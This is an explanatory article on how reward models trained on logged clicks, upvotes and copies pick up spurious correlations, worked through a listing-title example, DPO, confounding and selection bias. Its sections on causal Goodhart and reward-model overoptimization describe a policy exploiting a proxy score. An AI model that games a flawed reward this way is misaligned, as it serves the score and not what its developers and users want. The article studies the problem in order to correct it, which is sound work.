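# How reward models learn spurious correlations from logged data

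## Reward models, logged feedback and the difference between correlation and cause

A reward model scores texts and is trained on human reactions to them. Developers use its scores to train a language model to produce more text that scores well. They train chatbots this way, and also software that writes advertisements and headlines. The reactions can come from paid annotators or from logged data, which records which texts people clicked on, upvoted, copied or bought from in ordinary use. Logged data is cheap and plentiful, but a text in a log may have done well for reasons unrelated to its wording.

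*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of a language model that writes Airbnb listing titles to increase reservations. Cheap homes get more reservations regardless of title, and their hosts are the ones who write "affordable", so past records may show that listings with the word in the title do better. A model trained naively on these records can learn to treat the word as a way to increase reservations for any property. When asked for a title for a luxury riverside property, it may write "Affordable log chalet – perfect for solo travelers".

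This case is an illustration that nobody measured on real listings. It shows that the problem can arise even when the records are accurate. The word "affordable" does predict reservations, but it does not cause them. This is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature of a text and an outcome that the feature did not cause. Once the correlation influences the score, the result is reward misspecification, a gap between what the reward scores highly and what the developers want.

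### How developers train the scorer

The standard recipe starts from pairs. For some prompt $x$ (here, the details of a property), a person compares two texts and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, assumes that each text $t$ has a hidden score $r(x,t)$ and that only the gap between two scores affects the choice:

$$P(t_1 \succ t_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,t_1)}}{e^{r(x,t_1)} + e^{r(x,t_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,t_1) - r(x,t_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

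Equal scores give a 50% chance for each text. A gap of 1 gives the better text about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. To fit the scores, developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole thing to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $t_w$ for the text that won and $t_l$ for the one that lost, that means minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,t_w) - r(x,t_l)\big)\big].$$

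Preferences depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every text for the same prompt changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions which differ only by an amount set by the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same trained language model. In logged data, if a host tries two titles on the same flat at the same price, whatever the price adds to both scores cancels out. But if one title comes from a cheap flat and the other from an expensive one, the difference in price still affects the comparison.

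Logs often don't contain pairs at all, only a text and a number. Then the obvious method is regression: choose the scores that come closest to the recorded outcomes $Y_i$, for instance by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(Y_i - r(x_i,t_i)\big)^2.$$

The logged feedback might be a number, such as a click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times people saw the text), or a yes-or-no reaction. For a yes-or-no reaction, developers fit a classifier that outputs the probability of a yes. With enough data, the score for either kind of feedback moves towards the average outcome among similar records.

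The same log can sometimes be used for both methods. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with ads for which the advertiser had tried several texts while keeping the image, title and targeting fixed. They built pairs in which the text with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner, and they also tried predicting each text's rate directly. They preferred the pairs because direct prediction was worse at ordering similar texts, and a scorer mostly has to get the order right.

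Neither loss accounts for why a text succeeded, so a word that merely correlates with success lowers the prediction error as much as a word that causes it.

### From the score to the language model

The language model under training goes by the name of policy. It is a probability distribution $\pi(t \mid x)$ over possible outputs for each prompt. Reinforcement learning has the policy write texts, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards the ones that score well. Left alone, this process tends to wander off into strange text that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

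$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;t\sim\pi}\big[r(x,t)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(t\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(t\mid x)$ over the texts that the policy generates. It is zero if the policy still matches the reference. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to generate a certain title. The log ratio is then about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the title's score. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

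*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early demonstration of the approach, already included the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on texts like those it saw in training, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers can add other terms too. Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length because their policy tended to write ads that were too long. These terms do not correct errors in the reward model's scores. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the policy may need to move only a little to write a title with "affordable" in it.

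Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a known formula in terms of the reward, and they turned that formula around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t\mid x)} + (\text{a term that depends only on } x)$$

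The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(t_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(t_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of winning texts relative to losing ones, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. It needs no sampling from the policy, which reduces the compute required, and anyone with a log can build the pairs from it. According to *RELATE* (2026), which describes a system for writing advertising text, most existing approaches in that field generate candidate ads and then align them with feedback such as click logs, using DPO or a similar method. DPO passes the spurious correlation in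 the choice of winners and losers directly to the policy, with no separate scorer that someone could examine or correct first.

### What ends up in a log

Clicks are the most plentiful signal, but they are often a proxy for something else. Advertisers mostly want purchases, but Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases are so sparse that their rate is much noisier. *RELATE*, however, includes the rate of purchases and similar actions in its reward, along with measures of quality and diversity. Upvotes and star ratings express opinions, but only those of people who chose to give them.

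*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the user signals tried in Meta's social chatbots: a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a "love" reaction, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. For most of these, the team trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would trigger the signal. They found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and kept a Bradley-Terry model trained on annotators' comparisons as their main reward. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its team extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used them to train a reward model by ordinal regression, which predicts a place on an ordered scale. The model performed about as well as conventional reward models, or better. Records of ordinary use therefore contain real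 information about quality that is worth using.

Logs differ from annotation and experiments in how texts are matched with readers. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* that crowdsourcing projects assign texts to annotators at random, so their ratings amount to a randomised experiment. The drawback is that annotators read for pay and aren't looking for a place to stay. An A/B test randomly assigns versions to actual users. It gives the best evidence of the three, but Loghmani notes that such tests are expensive and often infeasible.

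Logged data lacks random assignment. Hosts write titles for their own homes, a ranking algorithm picks which homes to show to whom, and guests look at what interests them. The Facebook ads fall between this kind of log and a randomized experiment. The advertiser varied only the text, which rules out many confounders, but Meta's delivery system favours the variants that perform well, so chance alone may not have decided who saw which text.

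### The outcome with a different text

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe exactly what a log leaves out. For one guest looking at one listing on one evening, $Y(t)$ is 1 if the guest would book when the title reads $t$, and 0 if not. The effect of the wording on this guest is the difference between $Y(\text{"Affordable log chalet"})$ and $Y(\text{"Riverside log chalet"})$. But the guest sees only one title. The other outcome never happens, so more logging cannot recover it. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, calls this by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

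*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for epidemiologists, sorts people into four types by their two potential outcomes. The same types apply fairly well to guests. Some guests would book under either title (the glossary calls this type "doomed"), some would book only if the title included the word "affordable", some only if it didn't, and some would never book. A reservation under the "affordable" title could come from either of the first two types, and the log entry would look the same.

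The causal value of a text $t$ is an average that can be estimated: $\mathbb{E}[Y(t)]$, the average outcome if everyone in the relevant population saw $t$. Regression on a log instead estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=t]$, the average outcome among the people who did see $t$. Lin and colleagues base their argument on the difference between the two, using hate speech as their example. People who use hate speech are more likely to engage with hateful posts and also more likely to rate them well. The average rating among actual readers is therefore higher than it would be if everyone had to read the posts, so some of these posts would give the wrong signal to a language model being trained to stop producing hate speech.

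Randomly assigning titles to guests makes the two groups alike on average in budget, taste and everything else, so a difference in bookings larger than chance would explain must come from the titles. Random assignment doesn't reveal how each guest would have responded to the other title, as Bulbulia stresses, but it does allow a sound estimate of the average effect. That estimate is for the whole title. If the "affordable" titles also happen to be the short ones, for example, the experiment can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the length.

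Without random assignment, a log can still give the causal value under certain assumptions. Working out whether those assumptions hold takes most of the effort and requires the following four ideas.

A **confounder** influences both which text appears and how well that text does. In the listing case, price is a confounder because it affects both the host's choice of words and the guest's decision. Comparing titles only among homes at the same price would control for it. The host's diligence would be harder to control for, because careful hosts probably write better titles and also answer messages faster, and the log has no column for how careful they are.

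A **mediator** is a variable that the text changes and that in turn affects the outcome. A good title gets more people to open the listing, and some of those people book. Page views are therefore correlated with both the title and bookings, much as price is, but correcting for them would be a mistake because it would remove part of the title's real effect. An analyst can't always distinguish a mediator from a confounder using correlations alone, and needs some knowledge of what came first and what affects what.

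**Selection bias** arises when some texts or users are more likely than others to produce a recorded reaction. It distorts the log even if every recorded reaction is sincere. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give copying as an example in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. People copy a satisfactory answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy a reply in open conversation, however much they liked it. A reward model that treats "not copied" as "not good" will score replies lower just for being conversational. Users also tend to give feedback on the responses they feel strongly about, as Wang, Pan and colleagues observe in *CausalRM*. The probability that a user reacts is called a propensity, as is the probability that a user sees a given text in the first place.

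**Overlap**, or positivity, holds if every relevant combination of text features and circumstances occurs in the data. Igelström and colleagues distinguish combinations that can't occur from ones that happen to be missing from the sample, and both are a problem for a reward model. Hosts of luxury properties hardly ever write "affordable", so the log contains few or no records of what happens when they do. An analyst could know the price of every home and still have nothing to compare. Any score for "affordable" on a luxury riverside property is therefore extrapolated from cheap flats.

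## How an outside cause of success gets credited to the text

The gap between $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t]$, which regression learns from a log, and $\mathbb{E}[Y(t)]$, which the developers want, also changes what the language model is trained to do. Lin and colleagues write this as two optimisation problems. Training on the log looks for the policy that solves the one on the left, and the developers want the policy that solves the one on the right:

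$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t]\,\big] \qquad\qquad \max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y(t)]\,\big]$$

Both expressions average over the texts that the policy writes. They differ only in the number attached to each text, but that difference can make the two policies do opposite things. The example of listing titles shows how, using invented numbers.

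### A thousand listings

Suppose a site lists 1,000 homes, 500 cheap and 500 expensive, and each gets one visitor. Visitors book the cheap homes 30% of the time and the expensive ones 10% of the time, regardless of the title. Hosts have put "affordable" in the titles of 400 cheap homes and 50 expensive ones.

| | With "affordable" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap homes | 400 listings, 120 bookings | 100 listings, 30 bookings |
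| Dear homes | 50 listings, 5 bookings | 450 listings, 45 bookings |
| All homes | 450 listings, 125 bookings (27.8%) | 550 listings, 75 bookings (13.6%) |

The word has no effect on bookings here, yet homes with it in their titles are booked at twice the rate of homes without it. The whole gap comes from the mix of homes. About 89% of the titles with the word belong to cheap homes, compared with 18% of the titles without it. Cheap homes have a booking rate 20 percentage points higher than expensive ones, and multiplying that by the 71-point difference in the mix gives the gap of 14.1 points.

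Now suppose the word "affordable" puts off people who are looking for luxury, so that an expensive home with the word in its title books at 5% instead of 10%. The 50 expensive listings with the word now average 2.5 bookings in total instead of 5, and the booking rate for all titles with the word drops from 27.8% to 27.2%. That is still 13.6 points higher than the rate for titles without it. But if every title had the word, half the homes would book at 30% and half at 5%, for an average of 17.5%. The average would be 20% if no title had it, so the word's true average effect is to lower the booking rate by 2.5 points.

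It helps to split the observed gap in two. Write $T=1$ for a title with the word and $T=0$ for one without:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T{=}0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid T{=}1]}_{\text{effect where hosts used the word}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid T{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid T{=}0]}_{\text{difference that was there anyway}}$$

The effect term is about −0.6 points and the other term is about +14.1, and they sum to 13.6 before rounding. The harm hardly shows because hosts of expensive homes mostly avoid the word "affordable", so only 50 of the 450 titles that use it are on homes where it hurts.

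Suppose a policy puts "affordable" into a share $q$ of all titles, regardless of price. The reward model predicts a booking rate of $13.6 + 13.6q$ percent, but the real rate is $20 - 2.5q$ percent. Raising $q$ from 0 to 1 doubles the predicted rate and cuts the real rate by an eighth. Even the first few additions lower the real rate.

The price distorts the scores in this way only because the scorer is given the title without the price. A scorer given both could compare homes at similar prices. Among cheap homes, the booking rate is 30% with or without "affordable" in the title. Among expensive homes, it is 5% with the word and 10% without it. Even then, the 5% figure would rest on 50 listings and two or three bookings.

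### When the two averages agree

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out three conditions which together make the observed average equal to the causal one. They state the result for pairs of answers. For a single text, the argument fits on one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(t)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[Y(t)\mid T=t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t]$$

The left-hand equality needs **unconfoundedness**, meaning that the outcome a text would produce is independent of which text actually appeared. The right-hand equality needs **consistency**, meaning that the recorded outcome for a text is the outcome that text produces. The expression on the right is defined only if text $t$ had some chance of appearing, a condition called **positivity**, or overlap. Proposition 1 of the paper is the same statement for comparisons. Under these conditions, the chance that a person would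 prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$ equals the share who preferred $y$ among the people who saw that prompt and those two answers.

Consistency is often a formality, but it fails if the log holds a long title that phones cut short, because guests then responded to a different title from the one logged. Lin and colleagues also note that their notation rules out any influence of one person's text on another person's response. That assumption is doubtful in a market. If every host writes "affordable", the word no longer sets any home apart, and an average measured when half of them wrote it may no longer apply.

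Unconfoundedness fails in the listing example. Among homes whose hosts used the word, the average booking rate is 27.2%. If every host used it, the average would be 17.5%, so the left-hand equality is false. A weaker version can still hold, in which the outcomes are independent of the text among homes at the same price. An analyst can then compare titles within each price group and average over the groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give this conditional version for user characteristics.

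The weaker version requires developers to know and record everything that matters, but Lin and colleagues say that people rarely know the full set of confounders, particularly for text. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further, describing unobserved confounding as pervasive in nearly all observational data, including human feedback, and listing emotions, social norms and cultural context among the hidden factors. This seems right for logs but too broad for annotation. An annotator's bad mood lowers ratings, but if texts were assigned at random, the mood is unrelated to the wording and its effect averages out. Mood becomes a confounder when it also affects which texts a person reads, as it can when people choose for themselves.

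Logged data can't satisfy positivity if we take it literally, because a log contains a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and often at most one user has scored any given prompt and answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace each text with a set of features and assume that these capture everything about it that affects the reward. Then only the combinations of features have to occur in the data. We did the same in the listing example when we sorted every title into "with" or "without" and ignored the other words.

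Lin and colleagues worry less about overlap. They require that the policy never write a text that the data collection could not have included, and they doubt this will cause trouble, since developers usually fine-tune the model on the same kind of text beforehand. That is plausible in their setting, where texts were assigned at random. It is less reassuring for logged data, where a policy can use only familiar titles and still put them on homes where hosts almost never tried them.

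### Which confounders cancel in pairs

Pairs remove some of this trouble without anybody having to measure anything. Suppose the score behind a recorded choice has two parts: $r(x,t)$, which comes from the text, and $h(c)$, which comes from the circumstances $c$ in which it appeared. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

$$P(t_1 \succ t_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,t_1)-r(x,t_2)+h(c_1)-h(c_2)\big).$$

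If both texts appeared in the same circumstances, $c_1=c_2$ and the last two terms cancel exactly. For example, a flat's price cancels when one host tries two titles for the same flat, and a question's popularity cancels when both texts are answers to that question. This works even for confounders that nobody thought of.

When the winner is whichever text had the higher click-through rate, as in the Facebook ad pairs, more of the effect of outside causes cancels out. A busy month might double both rates or raise them by different amounts, but the label changes only if the order of the two rates changes.

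Circumstances that differ between the two texts don't cancel. Loghmani built 11,886 pairs from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about university life. Each pair held two answers to the same question, and the one users scored higher counted as preferred. The question's topic and quality cancel within a pair, but the day each answer was posted does not. In pairs with exactly one answer from a Monday, the Monday answer was preferred 958 times and the other answer 887 times.

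That is a win rate of 51.9%, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.08. The lean is small, and a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. Loghmani says only that it hints at confounding, which is about as much as this count can support. Regardless of this count, an answer posted earlier has had longer to collect votes, and comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove that advantage.

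A difference in circumstances doesn't always mislead the model, though. Suppose the true gap between two texts is 1 in log-odds, and timing adds 2 to one side or the other with equal probability, regardless of the wording. The better text wins 95% of the time when the timing favours it and 27% when it doesn't, or 61% overall. A model fitted to those wins would estimate a gap of 0.45, which is too small but still ranks the better text higher. Timing becomes a bigger problem when it is correlated with wording. If people who answer quickly also write briefly, and early answers collect more votes, the model attributes to brevity the votes that came from answering early.

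Then there are circumstances that change what the text does. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which suits a summary better than a piece of creative writing. Let $z$ be how concise an answer is and $\gamma$ the best level for the task, and let the reward fall with the squared distance from it, as $-(z-\gamma)^2$. The difference between two answers to the same prompt is then

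$$-(z_1-\gamma)^2+(z_2-\gamma)^2 = -(z_1-z_2)(z_1+z_2-2\gamma),$$

and $\gamma$ is still there. Say the best level is 3 for a summary and 1 for a story. An answer with $z=3$ beats one with $z=1$ by 4 points if the task is a summary, and loses by 4 points if it is a story. Both answers faced the same task, and the task still decides which one wins.

This does no harm if the model sees the task and has enough examples of each. If the model can't see the circumstance, the pairs give the average effect over whatever mix of circumstances produced them. In the listing example, "affordable" has no effect for cheap homes and loses 5 points for expensive ones. Suppose nine in ten of the hosts who tried both kinds of title had cheap homes. The average loss across their pairs would be half a point, even though each pair is a fair comparison. The average loss across all homes is 2.5 points, and for a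 luxury property it is 5.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar claim that a prompt rarely just adds the same amount to the reward of every answer. They support this with an example, but it's hard to think of many kinds of writing where the same wording would be best for every reader and purpose.

All of this also applies to direct preference optimisation, because it uses the same differences. It doesn't apply to a regression on single texts, where even the effect of the flat's price doesn't cancel out.

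### Causal Goodhart

People in AI safety call what happens to the Airbnb policy causal Goodhart. It is one of four mechanisms that Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identified in Goodhart's law. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) defines the causal mechanism as a case where the proxy and the goal are correlated, but not because the proxy causes the goal, so increasing the proxy may not advance the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball.

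*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the four mechanisms in more detail. In the regressional kind, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for favorable noise. In the extremal kind, very high scores lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The adversarial kind involves other agents with their own goals. The causal kind requires someone to intervene in the system instead of just selecting from it.

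Suppose the site in the thousand-listing example promotes homes that already have "affordable" in their titles. Those homes will book at 27.2%, exactly the rate predicted from the log, because they are mostly cheap. If a policy instead writes the word into every title, the rate is 17.5%. The same correlation is therefore good for choosing homes but useless for writing titles.

Manheim and Garrabrant further divide causal Goodhart by where the intervention happens. Someone can act on a shared cause of the metric and the goal, on a step between the two, or on the metric itself. They call acting on the metric itself "metric manipulation", as when a teacher changes the grades. Writing "affordable" without lowering the price seems to be metric manipulation too. If someone overlooks a shared cause but only selects, without intervening, Manheim and Garrabrant class the failure as regressional or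 extremal.

The case is harder to classify when a developer generates a hundred titles for one home and keeps the highest-scoring one. This resembles selection, though the home and its price are already fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the metric and the goal are no longer correlated once their shared cause is fixed, and they say that selection then resembles the extremal kind. The chosen title doesn't get the home any more bookings, however the case is classified.

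Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the taxonomy to reward models. Their example of causal Goodhart is answer length, which may correlate with quality because the two have a common cause. They also show that if regressional Goodhart were the only problem, and the noise were independent and well-behaved, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher true reward on average, though less than the score suggests. With confounding, the true reward can fall as the proxy score rises. In the listing example, the predicted rate rises from 13.6% to 27.2% while the true rate falls from 20% to 17.5%.

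Loghmani applied the term "causal Goodhart" to language models trained on outcome logs, arguing that earlier work on reward misspecification mostly studied human preference labels, while recorded outcomes are especially prone to confounding. Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 use of the term was slightly different. They stress that causal Goodhart doesn't require a mistake, because intervening can break a relationship that everyone had understood correctly. Their example is a region with so many windmills that they change the wind. Loghmani's case does involve a mistake, because the reward model's score for a word includes part of the effect of price. The term still fits because the policy intervenes by writing titles.

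### Whether more data or a larger model would help

More listings of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave it 16 points from the truth. With 1,000 listings, the 95% confidence interval around the observed gap of 13.6 points is roughly 5 points either way. With 100,000, it is half a point either way.

A log of titles and bookings can't reveal the error, because two different worlds would produce the same log. In one, price drives bookings and the word slightly reduces them. In the other, price makes no difference and the word raises bookings from 13.6% to 27.2%. The developers should drop the word in the first world and use it in every title in the second, but they can't tell which one they are in, however many rows they collect. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states the general result in Judea Pearl's notation. A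 model given only $P(Y\mid X)$ cannot compute $P(Y\mid do(X))$, where "do" means that somebody sets $X$, without further causal knowledge. Fokoué calls this a mathematical impossibility that neither data volume nor model capacity can remove.

One might hope that more varied data would do better. *causal confusion as an argument against the scaling*, a post on the Alignment Forum from the days of GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, argues that variety alone is not enough. Its example is someone who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun is out. When it is sunny, wearing shorts goes with buying ice cream 90% of the time, and otherwise 25% of the time. A model that doesn't see the weather has to settle on one number for shorts, and the right number depends on the climate:

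$$P(\text{ice cream}\mid \text{shorts}) = 0.90\,s + 0.25\,(1-s)$$

The post takes $s$ to be the overall share of sunny days, though strictly it should be the share among days with shorts. If $s$ is 80% in one city and 20% in another, the right predictions are 77% and 38%. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts days from both cities predicts 57.5%, which is wrong for both. Adding data from the city you care about, even without limit, doesn't fix this if data from the other city keeps coming in too. A label for the city or the weather would fix it, as would training data with the same mix as the place where the model is used.

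Even if wearing shorts is a good predictor of wanting ice cream, handing someone a pair of shorts does not make them want ice cream. The post suggests that doing so might even make them want it slightly less, since they would be cooler.

The apparent counter-evidence from Gao and colleagues tells us little about logs in which something besides the text helped to decide the outcome. They found that reward models with more training data held up better when a policy was optimised against them, and so did larger ones. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance, and beyond that all of them improved. But the labels came from a large "gold" reward model instead of people, and the answer it scored higher was always marked as preferred, so price and posting time could not affect them. Every error the smaller models made was therefore a failure to learn a function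 of the text, and more data does correct that kind of error.

*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a causal reward model with an ordinary predictive one, both trained on past records of how well different prompts worked. The causal model did better only once there was enough data, and its advantage grew as the records accumulated. The paper suggests that the predictive model may overfit to spurious associations. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that more data removes the noise from both models but leaves the predictive model biased.

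One objection is that a large language model is trained on far more text than the log. One reply to the Alignment Forum post points out that this text is full of causal explanations, from everyday ones to academic papers, and that people also learn most of their science from books, without running controlled trials. Another argues that the link from shorts to ice cream is a shallow pattern, and that a model compressing more and more text about shorts, ice cream and sunshine would eventually do better by learning the real structure. A third says that deep networks can learn hidden variables by themselves, such as "something that makes people buy shorts, sunscreen and ice cream".

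The post's reply was that a model can guess at such variables but can't know which guess is right without labels or interventions. The reply also expressed doubt that models would learn causal reasoning robustly, or that GPT-3's success on word problems amounted to doing mathematics robustly. The comparison with mathematics is no longer a good reason for pessimism, and a current model could probably explain why cheap flats have "affordable" in their titles.

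This is consistent with Fokoué, who allows for causal knowledge from outside the data. For a large language model, the rest of its training text is one such source. The disagreement, at least for reward models, is therefore about whether that knowledge affects the score.

A model that understands the outside cause will probably still credit it to the text by default, because even a model that fully understands the housing market gets the lowest regression loss on these titles by outputting 27.2% and 13.6%. One of the replies describes a model that learns both the causal structure and the spurious correlations, because using both gives the best predictions. Better understanding could even make the error worse. A small model might pick up only on "affordable", while a larger one could also work out from "studio" or "near the bus station" that a home is probably cheap, and raise those scores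 as well. In Loghmani's tests on news headlines, larger models ranked headlines better, but at every size, models trained on log-style data did worse than those trained on experiments.

Fresh data can help if the policy's own choices produce it. Suppose the policy puts "affordable" on half of all titles at random, whatever the price. The new log would show 17.5% with the word and 20% without it, and a reward model retrained on that log would get the sign of the word's effect right. If the policy puts the word on every title, however, the new log has no titles without it for comparison. The post suggests that continued training on whatever data comes in might just teach a model the new spurious correlations. It predicts that training through live interaction would work better, but leaves open whether that would be enough.

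Developers could also use a capable model's knowledge outside the regression, by asking it what probably affected both the titles and the bookings. Another reply to the post points out that even a model that is very good at causal inference may lack the data it needs. For example, it could identify price as a factor, but it couldn't compare homes that cost the same if nobody recorded the prices.

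## Users who choose their own prompts and decide when to react

In the listing example, the spurious correlation came from the home's price, which a developer could in principle record. In a chatbot's log, much of it comes from the user, who writes the prompt and so influences which answer appears. The user then judges the answer and decides whether to leave any trace of that judgement.

### The person who asks is also the judge

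Suppose two people type "How do I open a lock without the key?" One is locked out and wants instructions. The other is a parent checking whether the app is suitable for a teenager, and hopes for a refusal. Each person's aim determines which answer they prefer, so comparing two answers to the same prompt doesn't cancel the aim's effect. The aim also affects what people type, which makes it a confounder. People who want help mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets, and people who are testing for safety ask about locks and poisons more often than most users do.

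When users choose their own prompts, a reward model can learn what the people who usually send a given kind of prompt prefer. This does little harm if the same sort of people keep asking the same sort of thing, because the average judgement of people who ask about locks is a fair guide to what such people want. It can do harm when a user's aim is unusual for the prompt. For example, a tenant who is locked out and asks how to open a lock may get a refusal because most people who asked such questions in the log wanted one.

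In a case study of this problem, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Its prompts come from crowdworkers who were either looking for help or trying to provoke a harmful answer, and the labels are based on helpfulness in the first case and harmlessness in the second. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar added counterfactual labels, which give the answer that a person with the other aim would have preferred. This let them vary $\rho$, the share of training examples in which the aim matches the prompt. At $\rho = 0.5$ the aim is unrelated to the prompt, and at $\rho = 1.0$ everyone who asks for help judges by helpfulness and everyone who tries to provoke a harmful answer judges by harmlessness.

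The paper compares three designs. The base model is an ordinary reward model that also receives the user's aim as input. The multihead model has a shared body and a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model adds to the multihead design a small network trained to predict the user's aim from the shared body's internal representation, and training rewards the body when that prediction fails. If this works, the harmlessness output can't just learn rules for prompts about poisons, and has to rely on features of answers that also appear with other kinds of prompts. The drawback is that the body may discard useful information, since the kind of prompt often does matter to how good an answer is.

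At $\rho = 1.0$, accuracy on mismatched prompts was just below 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model could get a similar score without guessing. For example, if the two aims favour the same answer in half of all pairs, a model that ignored the stated aim and applied the standard that usually goes with the prompt would be right on that half and wrong on the other half, where the aims favour different answers.

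Accuracy improved as $\rho$ fell, as one would expect from the greater overlap. Of 10,000 training pairs, none are mismatched at $\rho = 1.0$, 1,000 at $\rho = 0.9$, and 5,000 at $\rho = 0.5$. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar offer their case studies as evidence that causally inspired designs can make reward models more robust. They may be right, but at $\rho = 1.0$ every design has to extrapolate, as with "affordable" on luxury homes.

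All three models were also given each user's aim, which real logs don't record. Guessing the aim from the prompt alone doesn't help, because the guess always agrees with the prompt and ρ returns to 1.0. Developers have to get the aim from another source, such as the rest of the conversation or a question to the user. They could also assign raters to prompts at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions of this general kind.

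### Satisfied users who leave no trace

Knowing every user's aim would still leave the users who never react. Wang and colleagues, whose method for learning from such logs is called ImplicitRM, describe a recorded reaction as a product:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Here $Y^*$ is 1 if the answer satisfied the user, and $T$ is 1 if the user was inclined to act on this occasion. The log contains a copy ($Y=1$) only if both are 1. The formula also covers likes and shares.

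Suppose factual answers satisfy 60% of users and 80% of the satisfied ones copy them, while chat replies satisfy 80% of users and only 10% of those copy anything. These numbers are invented. Two binary variables make four groups, and 100 answers of each kind would divide like this:

| Group | $Y^*$ | $T$ | In the log | Factual answers | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, active | 1 | 1 | copied | 48 | 8 |
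| Satisfied, passive | 1 | 0 | not copied | 12 | 72 |
| Dissatisfied, active | 0 | 1 | not copied | 32 | 2 |
| Dissatisfied, passive | 0 | 0 | not copied | 8 | 18 |

A naive reward model, which treats every uncopied answer as a failure, learns a success rate of 48% for factual answers and 8% for chat replies. It rates factual answers far higher, even though chat replies satisfied readers more often. Readers were satisfied with 12 of the 52 uncopied factual answers (23%) and 72 of the 92 uncopied chat replies (78%).

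If the reward model misranks an answer to a history question against a reply in a friendly chat, the error does no harm by itself, because the policy never has to choose between the two. It does harm on prompts that allow either kind of response. For example, if a user writes that they are dreading a job interview, the policy could talk it through with them or return a checklist of interview tips. The reward model has learned that users often copy text like the checklist, so it will probably score the checklist higher.

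### Counting rare reactions for more

Researchers on recommender systems ran into selective feedback earlier, because people choose which films to rate. A common remedy is inverse-propensity weighting, which *StableDR* (2022) traces in that field to a 2016 proposal. Each recorded reaction stands in for the ones that went unrecorded. If users rate a certain kind of text one time in ten, every rating of it counts ten times. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, write the resulting estimate of a model's average error as

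$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{o_i\, e_i}{\hat p_i},$$

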